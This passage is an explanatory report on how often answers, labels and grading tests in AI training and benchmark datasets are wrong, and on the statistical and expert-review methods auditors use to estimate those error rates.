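# Measured error rates in instruction-tuning, preference and benchmark datasets

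## The datasets and what counts as an error in them

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers first train it on a vast body of text, most of it from the web. They then turn it into an assistant by training it on much smaller datasets of tasks and answers, a phase called post-training. They test the result on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Nearly every item in the post-training and benchmark datasets includes an answer, a label or a program test that records what its makers considered correct. Auditors have estimated that anywhere from a few percent to over half of these records are wrong, depending on the dataset and on what they counted as an error.

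### Four kinds of data

Post-training usually has three stages, and each needs a different kind of data. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) calls them instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

A model does not reliably answer questions after its initial training, so developers first tune it on instructions. Given "What is the capital of France?", the untuned model may continue with questions about Germany and Italy. Instruction-tuning data pair requests with answers worth imitating. For example, an item might pair the request "Name two synonyms of 'quick'" with the answer "Fast and rapid." Training makes each word of the recorded answer more probable, and it gives false answers as much weight as true ones. Developers normally leave the request out of the calculation, so the model learns only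 from the answers.

A preference pair holds two answers to one request and a label that says which is better. Suppose the request is "In one sentence, why is the sky blue?" Answer A is one correct sentence, answer B is three correct paragraphs, and the label names A. Developers can train the assistant on such pairs directly, or they can first train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. In the widely used Bradley–Terry method, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, set out, the two scores r_A and r_B translate into a probability that a person prefers A:

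P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Answer A has a 50% probability of being preferred when the two scores are equal, and about 73% when A leads by one point. Training adjusts the scores to raise the probability of the answer labeled as better. If the label is reversed, training raises the worse answer's score and lowers the better one's.

RLVR data supply a task and an answer key, but no sample response for the model to imitate. The answer key is whatever the dataset records as correct, which may be a number, an option letter, a database query or a set of program tests. For example, the task might be "A train covers 150 km in 2 hours. What is its average speed in km/h?" and the key 75. The model writes attempts, a program compares each result with the key, and a match earns a fixed reward. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method along with a family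 of openly documented models. Its training recipe used about 939,000 requests for instruction tuning, 354,192 preference pairs and, according to Lambert's textbook, roughly 10,000 RLVR tasks.

Benchmark items often look like RLVR items, but developers use them for measurement and try to keep them out of training. An invented example is "Which planet is closest to the Sun? (A) Venus (B) Mercury (C) Earth (D) Mars", with the key B. The score is usually the share of items a model gets right. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a re-examination of a very hard test named Humanity's Last Exam, points out that when a key is wrong, a model can lose a mark for a valid answer and gain one for repeating the mistake. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on another openly documented model, notes that scores on some benchmarks level off near the rate of label errors. Past that point, a higher score may only mean closer agreement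 with the wrong keys.

Items in coding benchmarks have more parts. SWE-bench, for example, uses resolved bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure. The model receives the text of the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a change. Hidden tests then check that the change solves the problem and breaks nothing else, and every test must pass. Agent benchmarks, in which a model uses tools over many steps, have still more parts. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) lists an instruction, files, software dependencies, tools, a running environment, a reference solution and a verifier, and a fault in one of them can make a broken task look hard.

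Developers also use preference pairs as benchmarks to test reward models and judge models, which are language models that grade or compare answers.

### Where the items come from

People write some items from scratch. The Tülu 3 collection includes No Robots, whose 9,500 items come from expert workers, and part of OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote. Human errors are typically lapses, such as misreading the guidelines or clicking A while meaning B. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, name sloppiness, misunderstood instructions and technical problems with the labelling interface, and think that training and clearer guidelines can often reduce all three.

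Language models write much of the rest. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o short descriptions of imaginary people, from a set of about 250,000, and asked it to write a mathematics problem to suit each. GPT-4o also wrote the worked solutions, yielding about 220,000 items. The typical error in model-written data is a fluent answer that contains a false step or an invented fact. When one model writes both the problem and the solution, there is no answer from a textbook or teacher to check against. Even so, Lambert judges that model-written answers have largely replaced human-written ones in instruction tuning. The picture is more mixed for preference data, and benchmarks still depend on people for their answer keys.

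A preference label can also come from a rule, without anyone comparing the two answers. In one of Lambert's examples, a developer takes a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence begins with g. The developer has a model write one poem with that condition and one without it, then labels the first as the better answer to the full request. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes 125,000 pairs used to train Olmo 3, in which a model with 32 billion parameters wrote all the preferred answers and one with 0.6 billion wrote all the rejected ones. These labels depend only on which model wrote the answer, so a label is wrong whenever the smaller model wrote the better one.

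The remaining source is existing material, especially for benchmarks. Students assembled MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, from questions freely available online. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) describes several errors that this kind of copying introduces. In some multi-line chemistry questions, the text-extraction software turned the end of the question into option A and dropped option D. Cutting a question from five options to four can remove the correct one. A question about "equation 16" is useless without the page that contained the equation. Stanford AI Lab gives an example from scanned Thai exams, where the recognition software misread the Thai numeral seven as the similar-looking numeral three.

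Code repositories produce a different mismatch, because their tests check the change the programmers made, which may go beyond what the bug report asked for. Benchmarks also borrow from one another. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) traced wrong labels from older question sets into newer ones, whose makers had assumed the labels were correct.

### The kinds of fault

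The simplest error is a wrong answer key, such as 54 for the question "What is 7 × 8?" A key can also contradict its own explanation, as when the worked solution gives 56 but the answer field contains 54.

Some questions have no single right answer. "Who won the final in 2010?" is ambiguous because it doesn't name the sport, and a multiple-choice question is unsolvable if its correct option was lost in copying. Almost every question leaves something unsaid, so deciding which omissions count as errors takes judgment. Under the fairly strict rule in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), a missing assumption makes an item defective only if the intended answer depends on it and a reader cannot infer it unambiguously from the problem.

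An answer in instruction-tuning data can be true and still ignore the request. For example, if a user asks for a summary in French and the recorded answer is an accurate summary in English, checking only the facts would not catch the error.

An inverted pair is a preference pair in which the worse answer is labelled as better. For example, if the question is when the Berlin Wall fell and the two answers are 1989 and 1991, the pair is inverted if 1991 is labelled as better. Land and Bikel give a real example, a request for advice on business etiquette in Japan. The answer labelled as better includes the claim that women there are expected to lead business meetings, while the other answer covers hierarchy, formal titles and punctuality.

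The last kind of error is in the grading rule, and it can occur even when the question and the answer key are correct. Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a program that accepts only "4" and so rejects "$4.00". OpenAI distinguishes two forms of the problem in coding tasks. A narrow test requires a detail that the task never mentioned. In one SWE-bench item, the tests import a function named get_annotation, but the bug report doesn't mention that name, so a working fix that calls the function something else fails. A wide test checks for work that the task didn't ask for. Another item describes one defect in some number-theory code, but its tests also cover two other defects that the original programmers fixed in the same change.

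*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) makes a related distinction for agent benchmarks. Task validity fails when the task is impossible or has a shortcut, and outcome validity fails when the check scores the result incorrectly.

An audit's error rate depends on whether it counts only label errors or all flawed items. A label error is an item whose recorded answer, label or ranking is wrong by the audit's stated criterion. Flawed items also include those that are ambiguous, unsolvable or subject to a faulty grading rule. The physics audit classifies each answer marked wrong by whether the model, the grader or the benchmark was at fault. An audit that checks only questions and keys will miss the "$4.00" problem, because that fault appears only after a model answers.

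### Why disagreement is not in itself an error

Many audits and most preference datasets rely on human judgment, and careful judges often differ. Plank coined the term "human label variation" in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) for cases where more than one label is plausible, and distinguished it from errors such as slips of attention. Plank avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that the competing views cannot all be right.

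The distinction is hard to apply, since a record of two different labels looks the same in either case. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) built a test for it in *VariErr NLI*. Four annotators labelled pairs of sentences by whether the first makes the second true, makes it false or does neither, and wrote a reason for each label. At least a month later, they reviewed all the reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error only if none of the annotators who had given it still accepted their own reason for it.

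In one pair, the first sentence says the price of a newspaper insert may be "as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the second says inserts cost as much as $5. One annotator chose "true", reasoning that the price was 5 dollars, but withdrew the label on review. Another chose "false" and also withdrew it, although two colleagues found the reasoning acceptable. "False" counts as an error here because the criterion is the annotator's own review, but it would have been kept if the criterion had been colleagues' judgment.

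Preference pairs leave even more room for legitimate disagreement. Zhang and colleagues sorted the causes of disagreement in two preference datasets. They attribute most of it to unclear requests and to differences over style, such as length, layout or technical depth, and some to differing views on when a model should refuse. In one example, the user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer is 356 words long and the other is 53, and a judge who likes brevity can prefer the short one without being mistaken. Errors also cause some of the disagreement, partly because one judge may notice a false statement that another misses. Most users of the data cannot see these disagreements because, as Xu and colleagues observe, the major public preference datasets keep either one annotator's label or a single merged verdict.

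Land and Bikel consider near-tied pairs tolerable in training, where the noise averages out over many examples, but poor benchmark items, because each label in a benchmark counts as the truth.

Agreement does not prove a label right. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes a grading rule that accepts any answer containing the word "Paris" to a question about the capital of France. The rule is perfectly consistent, but it accepts the wrong answer "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is."

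### Error rate, discard rate and disagreement rate

Error rates, discard rates and disagreement rates are all used as measures of bad data, but they measure different things. In an invented dataset of 1,000 requests with answers, auditors check every answer against reference works and count it as an error if it states something false or fails to do what the request asked. They find 60 errors, so the error rate, the share of items that an audit judges wrong, is 6% by that criterion. A developer has a judge model score the same answers and keeps only the best 400, so the discard rate, the share of items that a filter removes, is 60%. Two careful readers separately mark whether each answer is good enough to use, and they differ on 200, so the disagreement rate is 20%.

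The wrong answers, the answers the filter discards and the answers the readers disagree on overlap only in part. Suppose the filter removes 45 of the 60 wrong answers. It has also discarded 555 answers without errors, perhaps because they were short or plain, and 15 of the 400 answers it kept (3.75%) are wrong. Suppose also that the readers disagree on 30 of the wrong answers. Their other 170 disagreements are over correct answers, and they agree on the remaining 30 wrong ones, in some cases because both missed the same mistake. Reporting the 60% discard rate as the error rate would overstate the true rate of 6% by a factor of ten.

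The figures also change for different reasons. If the auditors also counted unclear requests as flawed, and found 50 among the items they had passed, the share of flawed items would rise to 11%. If the developer kept 700 answers instead of 400, the discard rate would fall to 30% even though the answers were the same.

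## How an audit arrives at an error rate

MMLU has more than 14,000 questions, and the Tülu 3 instruction data contain about 939,000 requests. Auditors can rarely read every item in datasets of that size, so they check some and infer the error rate for the rest. Their choice of items affects the rate they report and what it means.

### Expert review of a random sample

The simplest method is to draw items at random, have people who know the subject check each one, and report the share they find wrong. Every item is equally likely to be checked, so this share is an estimate of the error rate in the whole dataset.

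Chance puts a margin around that estimate. If reviewers find a share p of errors among n items, an approximate 95% interval for the true rate is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Suppose experts find errors in 58 of 200 items, an error rate of 29%. The standard error is about 3.2 percentage points, and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 6.3 points. Halving the margin would take four times as many items.

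The formula fails when errors are very rare. For a sample of 100 items with no errors, it gives zero plus or minus zero, which implies that the whole dataset is certain to be clean. A better approach is to find the highest error rate that would still give such a sample a 5% chance of occurring. If a share p of the dataset is wrong, the chance of drawing 100 correct items is (1 − p)^100, which falls to 5% when p is about 3%, so the upper bound is about 3%. Dividing 3 by the number of items checked gives approximately the same bound. A clean sample of 30 items, for example, is compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%.

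These intervals account for sampling error but not for the reviewers' own mistakes, which can be considerable. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024), two experts separately judged whether short texts were consistent with their sources. On a set of difficult items, they gave the same verdict 75.7% of the time, rising to 93.2% after they discussed their differences. Most of the changed verdicts went from "consistent" to "inconsistent", because one expert had spotted a discrepancy that the other had overlooked.

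Random sampling is also an inefficient way to find rare errors. If 3% of a dataset is wrong, experts who read 200 items will find about six errors, and the margin of error of 2.4 percentage points is almost as large as the estimate. Many auditors therefore use a detector, a program that flags suspicious items for people to read.

### Confident learning

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) was the first systematic survey of label errors across widely used test sets. Its detector, confident learning, works on datasets whose labels come from a fixed list of classes, such as the kinds of object in a photograph.

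Auditors start with a classifier, a model that gives each class a probability. They use its predictions only for items that it did not see in training, since it might otherwise repeat a label it had memorized. Next they set a confidence threshold for each class j:

t_j = the average probability of j over all items labelled j

An item with a label other than j counts as a likely member of class j if the classifier's probability for j is at least the threshold t_j. If an item meets the thresholds of several classes, it counts only toward the most probable of them.

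Suppose the average probability of "cat" is 0.9 for photos labelled cat, and the average probability of "dog" is 0.6 for photos labelled dog. A photo labelled cat with a dog probability of 0.65 counts as a likely dog because it passes the dog threshold of 0.6. A photo labelled dog with a cat probability of 0.7 does not count as a likely cat because it falls short of the cat threshold of 0.9. Separate thresholds allow for a classifier that is more confident about some classes than others.

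The auditors then count the items in a table of given against likely labels, and scale each row to match the number of items with that label. For 1,000 photos, the result might look like this:

| Given label | Likely cat | Likely dog |
|---|---|---|
| Cat (500 photos) | 470 | 30 |
| Dog (500 photos) | 20 | 480 |

Fifty photos lie off the diagonal, so the estimated error rate is 5%. The auditors flag the 50 photos whose given label has a probability furthest below that of another class. The calculation assumes that the chance of a labeling mistake depends only on the photo's true class. A photo of a tiger may be more likely to be labeled "cheetah" than "CD player", but every photo of a tiger has the same chance of a wrong label.

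People then check the flags. Northcutt and colleagues showed each flagged item to five paid online workers and asked whether the given label, the classifier's alternative, both or neither fit. They counted an error when fewer than three of the five chose the given label alone. For the two largest datasets, they checked only a random sample of the flagged items.

Across ten test sets of images, text and sound, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags on average, and the error rate averaged at least 3.3%. It ranged from 0.15% in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.12% in QuickDraw, a set of doodles. The three text datasets ranged from 1.09% for newsgroup posts to 3.90% for Amazon reviews. In ImageNet, a collection of photographs, the workers confirmed 2,916 of 5,440 flags, which is about 6% of the 50,000 images. Many of these cases were ambiguous. A majority of workers agreed on the classifier's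 alternative for only 1,428 of them, and for most of the others they thought both labels fitted or could not reach a majority.

These rates are lower bounds because nobody had checked the unflagged items. To see what the detector had missed, experts examined 934 flagged and 1,000 unflagged ImageNet images. They judged the labels wrong on 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones. Since about 89% of ImageNet was unflagged, the missed errors add roughly 14 points and bring the estimate to about 20%.

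The higher estimate depends heavily on what counts as an error. In more than half of the unflagged errors, both labels fitted the image, and the classifier's alternative was clearly better for only 3.2% of the unflagged images. If only such images count as errors, the experts' results imply an error rate of about 5% for ImageNet as a whole.

### Disagreement by a group of judge models

Language models can detect label errors without any training on the dataset. Nahum and colleagues tried this on TRUE, a collection of datasets that record whether one text is factually consistent with another. They took 160 items from each of four datasets and gave them to GPT-4 and PaLM 2, using four differently worded prompts per model. They then averaged the resulting probabilities to get a single verdict and a confidence level for each item.

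When that verdict contradicted the dataset's label, two of the paper's authors judged the item without seeing the verdict or the label. In one of the errors they found, the source calls Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, but the dataset had labeled the sentence "She is the nominee in 2016" as inconsistent with it.

| Dataset | Kind of text | Models contradict label | Error rate in sample | Lower bound for full dataset |
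|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 11.6% |
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 15.8% |
| VitaminC | Fact verification | 17.5% | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 3.0% |

The last column comes from the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact binomial interval that remains reliable when errors are few. The table also shows how much we would overstate the error rate if we counted every label the models contradicted as wrong. In PAWS, only about 28% of the contradicted labels were wrong, compared with 62% in BEGIN. The models' confidence helped identify the errors. When it exceeded 95%, over two-thirds of the contradicted labels were wrong.

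The lower bounds allow for sampling variation, but the experts never saw the items on which the models agreed with the label, so any mistake the models shared with the dataset counted as correct. This design also favours the judge models. With only two possible labels, each correction replaces the dataset's label with the models' joint verdict, so the accuracy of that verdict can only rise. GPT-4's own accuracy rose from 73% to 83% on the corrected labels, moving it from third to first among nine models. The gain reflects real label errors, but checking the agreed items might reduce it.

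Nahum and colleagues also used SummEval, a set of 1,600 machine-written summaries that people had rated from 1 to 5 on qualities such as fluency. They report no error rate for it because each summary has several ratings and no single official label. They treated the median rating from online workers as the label and the median rating from experts as the truth. They considered only gaps of more than one point between the models and the workers, since including one-point gaps would have flagged over half the dataset. In those cases, the models' ratings were generally closer to the experts' than the workers' were.

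The measured error rate also depends on who checks the flagged examples. On the TRUE datasets, minimally screened online workers agreed with one another barely more often than chance would predict. On ImageNet, similar workers judged 42% of the flagged images to be mislabeled, while experts judged 41% of the same images to be mislabeled. Checking a photograph may take only a quick look, but comparing two texts for small discrepancies takes sustained attention.

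### Patterns in many models' answers

Exam designers have long looked for faulty questions by checking who answers them correctly. If strong students miss a question that weak students get right, the answer key is suspect. The same reasoning works for language models, because a wrong key tends to mark strong models' answers as incorrect, while a weak model may occasionally match the key by mistake.

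Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, developed this idea into the framework behind the Stanford AI Lab examples of grading and scanning errors. They start from the common practice of summing up a model by its average score. If that score captures everything the answers reveal about a model's ability, and answers to different questions are otherwise independent, the chance of a correct answer follows the Rasch model:

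P(model i answers question j correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − z_j))

Here θ_i is the model's ability and z_j is the question's difficulty. A more able model has a better chance on every question, so models that get one question right should not tend to get the others wrong. Truong and colleagues check this with three statistics. Two measure how a question correlates with the other questions, and the third measures how it correlates with the total score. A negative value marks the question for review. It is weaker evidence of a flaw when a benchmark tests several unrelated skills, because a sound question can then correlate negatively with the rest.

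In one audit, researchers collected the answers of 40 to 91 language models on each of nine benchmarks, and reviewers examined the 50 most suspicious questions in each. In the benchmark where this ranking was most accurate, 42 of the 50 questions (84%) were flawed. This figure is the precision at the top of a ranked list, not the error rate of any benchmark.

Recall, the share of all errors that a detector flags, is harder to establish. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Truong and colleagues had a list from an earlier revision of 88 flawed questions among 997. None of their statistics flagged all 88. Their reviewer also found 16 flawed questions that were not on the list, so the list used to measure recall was incomplete.

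Part of the difference came from what counted as a flaw. The earlier revision covered ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys, while Truong and colleagues also counted grading faults. They found flaws in about 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions. Roughly 28 of those had a grading fault, one had a wrong key and one was ambiguous, so an audit limited to questions and keys would have reported about 2%.

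Land and Bikel used a more flexible version of the same approach, on 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Their formula belongs to item response theory, the branch of statistics that deals with test questions:

P(correct) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

The model's ability is *θ*, the item's difficulty is *b*, and *a* controls how sharply the chance of success changes with ability. The floor *c* is a very weak model's chance of success, and the ceiling *d* is an arbitrarily strong model's chance. A sound item should have a ceiling near 1, even if it is difficult. When the key is wrong, even the strongest models seldom match it, so the ceiling is low. Land and Bikel fitted each item twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once at 0, and flagged the item if the second fit was better.

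Land and Bikel's method flagged 874 of the 19,164 items they fitted. Of the flagged items, 81% were either mislabelled or had no single defensible answer. Among the 200 strongest flags, excluding items with no single answer, 95% were mislabelled. GPT-5.4, a language model, made these judgements after reading other models' arguments for and against each label. Land and Bikel also reviewed the strongest flags by hand and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes endorsed a label when the item was a matter of taste.

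The flags make it possible to trace individual errors to their origin. One problem asks how far a hawk's dropped prey travels along a curved path, and the original answer is 209.1 metres. In MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, the problem became a question with ten options, and the answer key changed to 198.7 metres. JudgeBench, a test of judge models, took its key from MMLU-Pro and labelled an answer of 198.7 metres as the better one in a pair.

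Response patterns cannot always distinguish a wrong answer key from a question with a plausible wrong option. In GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions written by experts, weak models may guess at random while strong ones settle on a plausible wrong option. The method flagged six of the 165 GPQA Diamond items. Land and Bikel counted all six as false alarms because they treated the GPQA keys as correct, since judging them takes specialist knowledge.

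The results also depend on having many varied models. With all 114, 98% of the 100 most strongly flagged items were mislabelled, again excluding items with no single answer. With seven models, precision fell to 71%. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations, and note that tests for people usually draw on thousands of test takers. Models often share training data, so their answers provide less information than those of the same number of independent test takers. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) raises the related concern that benchmark data often depart from the conditions of human testing for which the standard methods were designed.

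### From flags to an error rate

A detector produces a list of flags, and turning the list into an error rate takes both the detector's recall and its precision, the share of flagged items that prove to be errors:

error rate = (flags × precision) / (recall × number of items)

Suppose a detector flags 100 items in a dataset of 1,000, and reviewers confirm that 50 of them are errors. Precision is 50%, and the audit has proved an error rate of at least 5%. If recall is 40%, those 50 are 40% of all the errors, so the dataset contains 125 and the implied error rate is 12.5%. A recall of 40% is realistic, since flagging items where all the models disagree with the labelled answer achieves about that on MMLU.

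The estimated error rate depends heavily on recall. With the same 50 confirmed errors, a recall of 50% would imply an error rate of 10%, and a recall of 20% would imply 25%. Auditors can estimate recall by checking a random sample of the unflagged items. In the example, 75 errors remain among 900 unflagged items, so a sample of 200 would contain about 17. The binomial interval for that sample would give an error rate for the whole dataset of between about 9% and 16%.

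The correction for missed errors can be large. In ImageNet, confirmed flags covered about 6% of the images, but experts estimated that about 20% of the whole set had errors, so recall was only around 30%.

Land and Bikel's results allow a similar calculation. GPT-5.4 classified about 708 of their 874 flagged items, or 3.7% of the items they fitted, as mislabelled or having no single defensible answer. It classified about 3% of the unflagged items the same way, or roughly 550 more. The combined error rate is about 6.6%, and flagging caught a little over half of the errors. Because GPT-5.4 classified both groups, any systematic errors in its verdicts also affect this estimate.

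### Errors that the models do not reveal

Some auditors examine only the items that strong models fail, as OpenAI did in its audit of SWE-bench. This finds faults quickly, because broken tasks are among the few that a very capable model will reliably fail. But the resulting percentage is the error rate among the failed items, which can be far from the error rate of the whole benchmark.

If the best models fail 100 of a benchmark's 500 tasks and reviewers find flaws in 60 of those 100, the error rate is 60% among the failed tasks, but the audit has proved flaws in only 12% of the benchmark. The true share is probably higher, because models can also pass flawed tasks. A lenient test may accept a faulty program, or a model may have memorized a wrong answer key. If the reviewers then checked a random 100 of the 400 passed tasks and found five flawed, they would estimate 20 flawed tasks among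 all 400, bringing the total to 80, or 16% of the benchmark.

Audits based on disagreement between models and labels cannot detect an error that the models also make. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong. A judge model that gets 90 of those items right will flag 90 errors. A judge that makes the same mistakes as the people or models that wrote the labels may agree with 60 of the wrong labels and flag only 40, which would make the same dataset look cleaner.

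Models reproduce label errors. Northcutt and colleagues looked at the 1,428 ImageNet images for which workers had agreed on a replacement label. NASNet, a large classifier, gave the original, wrong label for 19.6% of them, while ResNet-18, a much smaller one, did so for 6.5%. Large models may do this more often because they learn the regular patterns in human labelling mistakes.

Land and Bikel found a more extreme case in Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model with high scores on a public leaderboard. Its preferences matched the recorded label on 78% of the items their method had flagged as mislabelled, compared with 38% for other reward models. An auditor who used it as a judge would have missed most of those errors. Its developers trained it on 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, which may have overlapped with the benchmarks. They may also have tuned it, directly or indirectly,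 to do well on those benchmarks. Land and Bikel could not tell which, because the training data are not public.

Using more judge models helps only if they make different mistakes. Before fitting their formula, Land and Bikel set aside 1,685 items on which every generative model gave the same answer, because such items contain no information about the models' relative ability. The models all contradicted the label on 27 of these items, and manual inspection found that 22 were mislabelled and five were a matter of taste. On the rest, the models all agreed with the label. Most of those labels are probably right, but any wrong ones cannot be identified from the models' answers. Finding them would require checking a random sample of the items against a source that does not depend on the models.

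## Error rates in question-and-answer benchmarks

Auditors have found errors in a few percent of questions in school and college benchmarks, and in a quarter or more of questions in some of the hardest expert benchmarks. Part of the difference comes from how developers collect hard questions.

### School and college questions

Gema and colleagues checked 5,700 MMLU questions by hand and released the annotated set as MMLU-Redux. Fourteen experts read 100 randomly chosen questions from each of the benchmark's 57 subjects and traced them to their original sources where they could.

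For each question, the expert first checked whether the wording was clear and complete, then whether the options were. The expert then determined how many options were correct and, if there was exactly one, compared it with the answer key. A failure at any step counted as an error, so the audit counted other flaws as well as wrong keys.

By this criterion, just over 9% of the 5,700 questions had errors. Each subject contributed 100 questions regardless of its size, so small subjects were overrepresented. After adjusting for size, Gema and colleagues estimated an error rate of 6.49% for all of MMLU, or about 910 of its 14,042 questions.

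Virology was the worst subject, with errors in 57% of the sampled questions, give or take about ten percentage points. Roughly a third of the virology questions had a wrong key, often on simple points such as the word for a disease that spreads worldwide. In another virology question, the keyed answer for the best way to prevent future Ebola outbreaks is to send EU and US army teams to West Africa. Gema and colleagues suspect that something went wrong when the students copied the questions from a textbook's quizzes. Errors also appeared in 26% of the logical fallacies questions and more than 20% of the college chemistry questions.

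Some of these verdicts are debatable. Many law questions implicitly assume US law, and two reputable sources support different answers to one question about corruption in Ethiopia. Three annotators compared their verdicts on five of the worst subjects using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. On whether a question had any error, kappa ranged from 0.64 for human sexuality to 1.0 for formal logic.

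In December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder used models' answers to search MMLU for incorrect answer keys. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they gave 5,406 questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer, which differed from the key. Yue and Vance could settle 63 of these disputes, and the key was wrong in every one. The models' shared answer was right in 61 of those 63.

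One of the disputed questions asks how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and GDP. In the answer key, both fall. The models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

Unanimous opposition was a precise sign of a wrong key, but it missed most of the known errors. Of the 85 keys in this set that MMLU-Redux had already corrected, the 12 models unanimously opposed only 34 (40%). Yue and Vance's search found 29 new errors, so at least 114 of the 5,406 keys (2.1%) were wrong. This rate is well below 6.49%, partly because it excludes unclear questions and questions with several right answers.

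If both searches covered all 5,406 questions, the experts overlooked 29 of the 63 wrong keys that the models found. The two searches then also give a rough estimate of the total number of errors, including those that both missed. The models caught 40% of the errors that the experts had found. If they also caught 40% of the errors that the experts missed, their 63 confirmed errors imply a total of about 158, or 2.9% of the questions. The true figure is probably higher, since obvious mistakes are easier for both experts and models to notice.

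When models make the same mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence that a label is wrong. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) applied the same test to MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions about images, with three models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64–74% of cases, compared with 26–27% after the researchers shuffled the answers to break any link between them. On 134 questions (8.9%), every model that gave a readable answer disagreed with the label. People would still need to check these questions to confirm whether the labels are wrong.

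The measured error rate for GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics benchmark, depends mostly on what the auditors counted. Vendrow and colleagues (2025) estimated it at roughly 5% in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* The much higher count by Truong and colleagues consisted mostly of grading faults. Vendrow and colleagues also produced "platinum" revisions of GSM8K and other older benchmarks, correcting or removing the faulty questions. These corrections make an easy benchmark useful again, because any remaining failures are due to the model.

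### Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA

By the time leading models were scoring above 90% on MMLU, researchers wanted a much harder benchmark. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions written by specialists in mathematics, the sciences, engineering and the humanities.

In July 2025 Andrew White of FutureHouse, an organization that builds AI for scientific research, reported that 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) had answers that conflicted with published research. HLE's makers later put the figure at 18% for questions in this area. Neither figure applies to HLE as a whole, because a large part of the test is mathematics, where the questions have different flaws.

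*HLE-Verified*, by researchers at Alibaba, covered all 2,500 items. Outside specialists judged each item's question, answer and written explanation separately. Several models also attempted each question eight times, and internal experts then reviewed the evidence. They passed an item unchanged only if they had positive grounds to think its question and answer were sound, and 668 items (27%) met that standard.

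The researchers then tried to repair the rest without changing what each question was meant to test. Two expert teams worked independently on each repair, and internal experts chose between their versions or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised items (46%). The other 689 (28%) remained uncertain because specialists disagreed or the teams lacked the knowledge or references to settle the matter.

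The 1,832 items that did not pass unchanged make up 73% of the total, but this is not an error rate. It includes uncertain items and items whose only fault was in the explanation, which does not affect scoring. Most of the 1,832 items had valid questions and about half had valid answers, but more had wrong explanations than valid ones. In mathematics, 36.8% of these items had a wrong answer and 65.9% had a wrong explanation. In biology and medicine, the figures were 38.2% and 66.4%.

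In physics, engineering and the humanities, the experts left around 70% of the answers undecided.

The models' scores can be used to estimate how many revisions affected the question or answer. GPT-5.2 gained 38.04 percentage points on the text-only items with a revised question or answer, and 9.95 points on all text-only items. If its score on the other items stayed the same, the revised ones make up about 26% of text-only items (9.95 / 38.04). The same calculation for six other models gives between 24% and 29%. So about a quarter of HLE had a repairable fault that could affect a score, and a little under half of the 1,143 revisions probably concerned only the explanation. Some of the 689 uncertain items must be faulty too.

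Incorrect answers made up between 71% and 97% of the repaired answer faults, depending on the subject. The rest were incomplete, vague or badly formatted answers. In one medical item, the patient has a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which moves the eye. The original key placed the damage in the reticular formation, a network that runs through the brainstem, but the nerve's control centre is in the midbrain. Faults in the questions were often smaller. In computer science, 94.6% of them were errors of notation or terminology that obscured the meaning.

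Evidence on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, is much thinner, and Land and Bikel assumed its answer keys were correct. 0dev's *Audit of Major LLM Benchmarks Reveals 12% of Questions Were Broken*, an anonymous summary, reports faults in up to 12% of the questions in GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MMMU-Pro. It also reports that the best models score about 98% on the cleaned versions, after levelling off at 92–93% on GPQA Diamond. The 12% is a maximum across the three benchmarks, not a rate for GPQA alone. If the 98% figure is right, faults in the benchmark caused at least some of the remaining failures on GPQA.

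### Research and competition mathematics

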